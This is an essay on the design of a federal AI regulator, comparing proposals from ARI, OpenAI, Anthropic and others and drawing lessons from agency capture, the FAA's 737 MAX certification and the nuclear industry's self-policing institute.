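ARI published that design in August as *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework, as California already requires, but a federal regulator would decide what counts as an adequate one. The regulator would review that standard regularly and could not accept a lower margin of safety than before.

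Government examiners would check whether a lab follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. If a healthy market of private verifiers develops, they could take over much of the work of checking whether labs follow their frameworks. Each lab would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. The government would permanently keep the job of judging the frameworks, along with a share of all examinations, so that its staff could still judge the quality of private verifiers' work.

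Senior officials could order a lab to stop developing, using or releasing a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a court by the following Monday to keep its June restrictions on Anthropic, the last of which actually stayed in place for 18 days. (Its export powers would still offer a way round the rule unless Congress limited them as well.)

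Two parts of ARI's plan could cause trouble. ARI wants labs to halt work on a model during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, but it set no deadline for resolving the dispute. A slow regulator could hold up a model for a long time without formally refusing it. The system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Opponents could end it just by blocking the renewal, which would reverse the advantage that Moe saw for an agency's supporters.

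Although ARI is a critic of the industry, it also has links to it. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former congressman, helped to found Public First Action, a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The wording on preemption in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also matches several sentences of Anthropic's June framework almost exactly. Anthropic could therefore expect to do better than its rivals when measured against ARI's views. But these links don't show that Anthropic controls ARI, whose August design is considerably tougher than anything Anthropic has proposed.

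### How the labs' designs score

| Design | Government sets binding standards | Independent audits are mandatory | States may go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's licence, 2023 | Partly: an agency would require models to pass tests, but OpenAI did not specify who would write them | Yes: experts outside the company and the agency would audit labs | Unclear: OpenAI did not settle the question |
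| Microsoft's licence, 2023 | Yes: an agency would set conditions for models and data centres | Unclear: Microsoft concentrated on the agency's approval | Unclear: Microsoft did not settle the question |
| Google's hub-and-spoke plan, 2023 | Partly: sector agencies could bind their own industries, but the hub would only advise | No: there would be no general duty for frontier labs | Unclear: Google concentrated on federal agencies |
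| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Partly: CAISI would develop standards, but labs would write their own safety frameworks | Mostly: yearly audits and a CAISI evaluation, though a lab could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline | No: federal law would displace state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Partly: labs would write their own frameworks, but a finding of significant risk would be a violation | Yes: an outside evaluator would publish a review | Partly: states would lose only the functions that Congress expressly took over |
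| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No: Commerce could not define a safe model | Partly: labs would need outside assessments, but Commerce could not set standards for evaluators | No: the draft would limit state laws, though Anthropic has promised to revise the wording |
| The labs' planned standards authority | No: the labs would control the body that writes them | No: a lab could refuse to join | Yes: a private body cannot displace state law |

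No design fully meets all three demands. Anthropic's June framework comes closest of the 2026 proposals. On standards, its October draft falls further short than OpenAI's blueprint. The most common weakness is that the lab would write the safety framework that others use to judge it. ARI overstated the problem when it wrote that no proposal required labs' practices to be adequate, because Anthropic's framework would let the agency act on a finding of significant risk even if the lab had kept every promise.

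A high score would not guarantee much protection. The signatories did not explicitly ask for a power to block releases, although "enforceable" standards might include one. An agency could also formally meet all three demands and lack the staff to write a sensible standard.

### What the demands leave out

The letter to the Senate did not mention money, hiring, jobs in industry or who else could enforce the law. *Insulating Agencies* (2010), by the New York University law professor Rachel Barkow, argued that such details mattered at least as much as the traditional marks of independence, and that lawyers paid too much attention to whether a president could dismiss an agency's head. An industry that lobbies hard against a scattered public can capture an agency in many other ways. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress usually can't restrict dismissal, so the other protections matter more.

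*Funding.* Barkow preferred compulsory fees from the regulated industry to annual funding from Congress. Even the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals directly with Congress, went decades without a budget increase. But two federal banking regulators were funded by fees from banks and thrifts that could choose their regulator. The agencies competed for them by overriding state consumer protection laws, which Barkow thought contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AI labs should therefore have to pay their regulator but not be able to choose it, which is roughly New York's system. OpenAI wanted Congress to fund CAISI. ARI wanted "dedicated funding" for government examiners but didn't name a source.

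Protected funding only helps a regulator if its officials are willing to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment, and that summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

A statute can require an agency's leaders to know the subject. For example, two of the five members of the board that oversees company auditors must be accountants, and members of a federal nuclear safety board must be respected experts in the field. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for a similar requirement. It would make it harder for a president to appoint a loyalist without expertise, but many qualified candidates would come from the labs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the general problem that officials who know they lack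 expertise turn to the dominant companies for it.

*Jobs in industry.* Members of the Federal Reserve's board may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving, unless they have served a full term. Barkow thought such limits helped a little. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission were slow to act against abusive trading in mutual funds, partly because many expected to go to work for the firms and lawyers they dealt with. New York's attorney general acted first. ARI would restrict moves between labs and examiners, both government and private. Anthropic suggested cooling-off periods for private evaluators, but OpenAI proposed none for lab researchers on temporary tours in government. A long ban might deter nearly everyone with the right skills, because a lab may pay several times a government salary. Higher pay would help, as Barkow suggested, though the government is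 unlikely to match the labs.

*Rival enforcers.* Barkow wanted to let states set stricter rules and let their attorneys general enforce federal ones. Most state attorneys general are elected, and some always belong to the party that does not hold the White House. State enforcement surged in the 1980s when the federal government was deregulating. Two enforcers may each leave the work to the other, so Barkow would give one agency the main responsibility. ARI would keep state law in place but let only the federal government penalize violations of federal standards. If the federal regulator did nothing, a state without its own AI law would have little to enforce.

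Barkow also warned against giving an agency conflicting jobs. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s. OpenAI wants the evaluator to sit in the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's draft bill puts enforcement there. The department also runs a programme to sell American AI abroad, so it might hesitate to announce that a leading American model is dangerous.

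Better design may also come too late to prevent industry from capturing an agency. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, Nicholas Bagley argued that Barkow had largely left open what to do about an agency that was already captured. Congress would need good information about the problem and the will to fix it, and might take a very long time to act. That is a reason to settle funding and employment rules before CAISI gains much power. The Tobin Project, a research organisation, lists easier measures that an agency could add later, including staff whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

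### How the FAA certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for an AI regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. Official inquiries found that the agency had understood too little of what it was approving.

The FAA cannot check every part of an airliner itself, so the law lets it delegate some of this work. For decades it appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who reported to the agency on the work. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who certified its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

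Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing originally designed it to make small adjustments in unusual high-speed conditions, but during development extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

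The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA as Boeing employees reported undue pressure. The committee blamed Boeing's mistakes and secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

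The agency was also slow to use its power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and most other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. An AI agency with clear evidence and full legal authority might also delay, especially if ordering a company to stop would hurt one of the country's most valuable companies.

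Delegation can coexist with a good safety record. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers did much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. In 2020 Congress kept this system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them.

The labs' designs avoid some of Boeing's problems. Under OpenAI's plan, government staff would test the models, and under Anthropic's, the evaluator could not have a financial interest in the lab. Neither plan would let a lab's own employees certify its models for the government. But MCAS became dangerous after a change during development, and labs also change their models and safeguards after testing them. Under OpenAI's plan, a lab that wrongly considered an update too minor for another evaluation could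 leave CAISI as uninformed as the FAA was. ARI's proposal to permanently reserve a share of examinations for government staff is a sensible response to this history, because an agency that only reads other people's reports gradually loses the ability to question them.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Industries have sometimes policed themselves well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. Teams that include experts from other plants inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn the grades in front of their peers, but the institute does not publish them.

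American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Some of the improvement came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which also became stricter after the accident. But Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the institute had made a large difference.

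Rees took the title from the industry's view that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Each company therefore had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants. Most electricity companies were also regional monopolies at the time, so they could share their best methods without losing customers to each other. The industry's insurer required membership in the institute and took its grades into account, so a bad grade could cost a company money as well as embarrass it.

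The institute also depended on the government, because peer pressure worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would shut a reactor. For years the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner made few real improvements. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's leaders soon left.

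Neither body caught every problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could build something similar with their planned standards authority. They share some of the nuclear industry's vulnerability, since a disaster with one lab's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers and have good reasons to hide their methods from each other. No federal regulator yet has a clear general power to shut down a dangerous model, and no insurer makes membership a condition of cover. The authority would work better alongside a regulator with real powers than as a substitute for one. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling,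 modeled on the nuclear industry's, to supplement government oversight.

### How AI companies influence policy

The best study of the subject is small. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how industry was influencing American AI policy. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. Nobody the researchers approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each of several methods of influence as important.

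| Method | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only the favourable parts | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
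| Media capture | Influence how journalists cover AI | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or prestige to politicians | 4 |

Most of the experts did not believe industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out competitors. Only three discussed the use of policy to limit competition, and two doubted it was happening. This fits the finding that the 2026 proposals would do little to keep out ordinary startups.

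None of the experts suggested that companies were seeking capture through the way government bodies are structured. But the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 had properly begun and more than two years before the rival frameworks, when there was hardly any structure to argue about, so this is weak evidence that agency structure did not matter to the labs. The finding on agenda-setting is more useful today. Some experts feared that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments would set the terms for regulation, and California later centred its law on the published safety framework, which the labs had pioneered. A lab that publishes a design for its regulator sets the agenda in the same way, even if the design is good.

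In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 examples of similar behaviour in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles are a poor basis for measuring it because journalists rarely report on meetings where nothing improper happened.

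Spending has grown quickly. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. The campaign money is larger. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By May 2026 it had spent well over $1 million against Bores's campaign for Congress, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). Funds backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

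Anthropic's $20 million went to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A fund linked to the group ran advertisements for Bores. But money did not reliably buy results. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

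### Do the labs lobby for the designs they publish?

Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. OpenAI was an early example. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under a bill that, unlike Altman's agency, was likely to become law. OpenAI replied that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI and had shared its views at officials' request.

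OpenAI's lobbying in the states fits its published plans better. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI modeled its "reverse federalism" on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Many privacy advocates considered those laws giveaways because people could not sue under them. Lehane also said that OpenAI had been particularly successful through the governors of California and New York, who worried that their states would lose business if laws were strict. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom denied that any one company had engineered his decisions.

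Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, accused the company of consistently weakening the California and New York bills. Lehane replied that government had "a really important role to play", and that relatively strong safety rules would help win public confidence. OpenAI's position on the Illinois bill partly supports Lehane. Calvin had expected the company to push for a law without audits, like the California and New York laws. OpenAI instead endorsed the audits, and a few weeks later it put the same requirement in its blueprint.

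Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with this. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and Leading the Future says it wants national rules for AI. But the fund campaigned against the sponsor of a state law that OpenAI had publicly supported and later named as a foundation for federal legislation. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that sponsoring such a law was risky, whatever OpenAI told them.

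Anthropic has lobbied for the disclosure rules in its framework but not for the strongest version of the power to block releases, as its October draft and its objections to the Senate's bill showed. It can fairly reply that it offered the powers it proposed in June as a range of options and never promised to support the strongest. But no bill that Anthropic is publicly known to have drafted would let an agency block a model merely because an evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.
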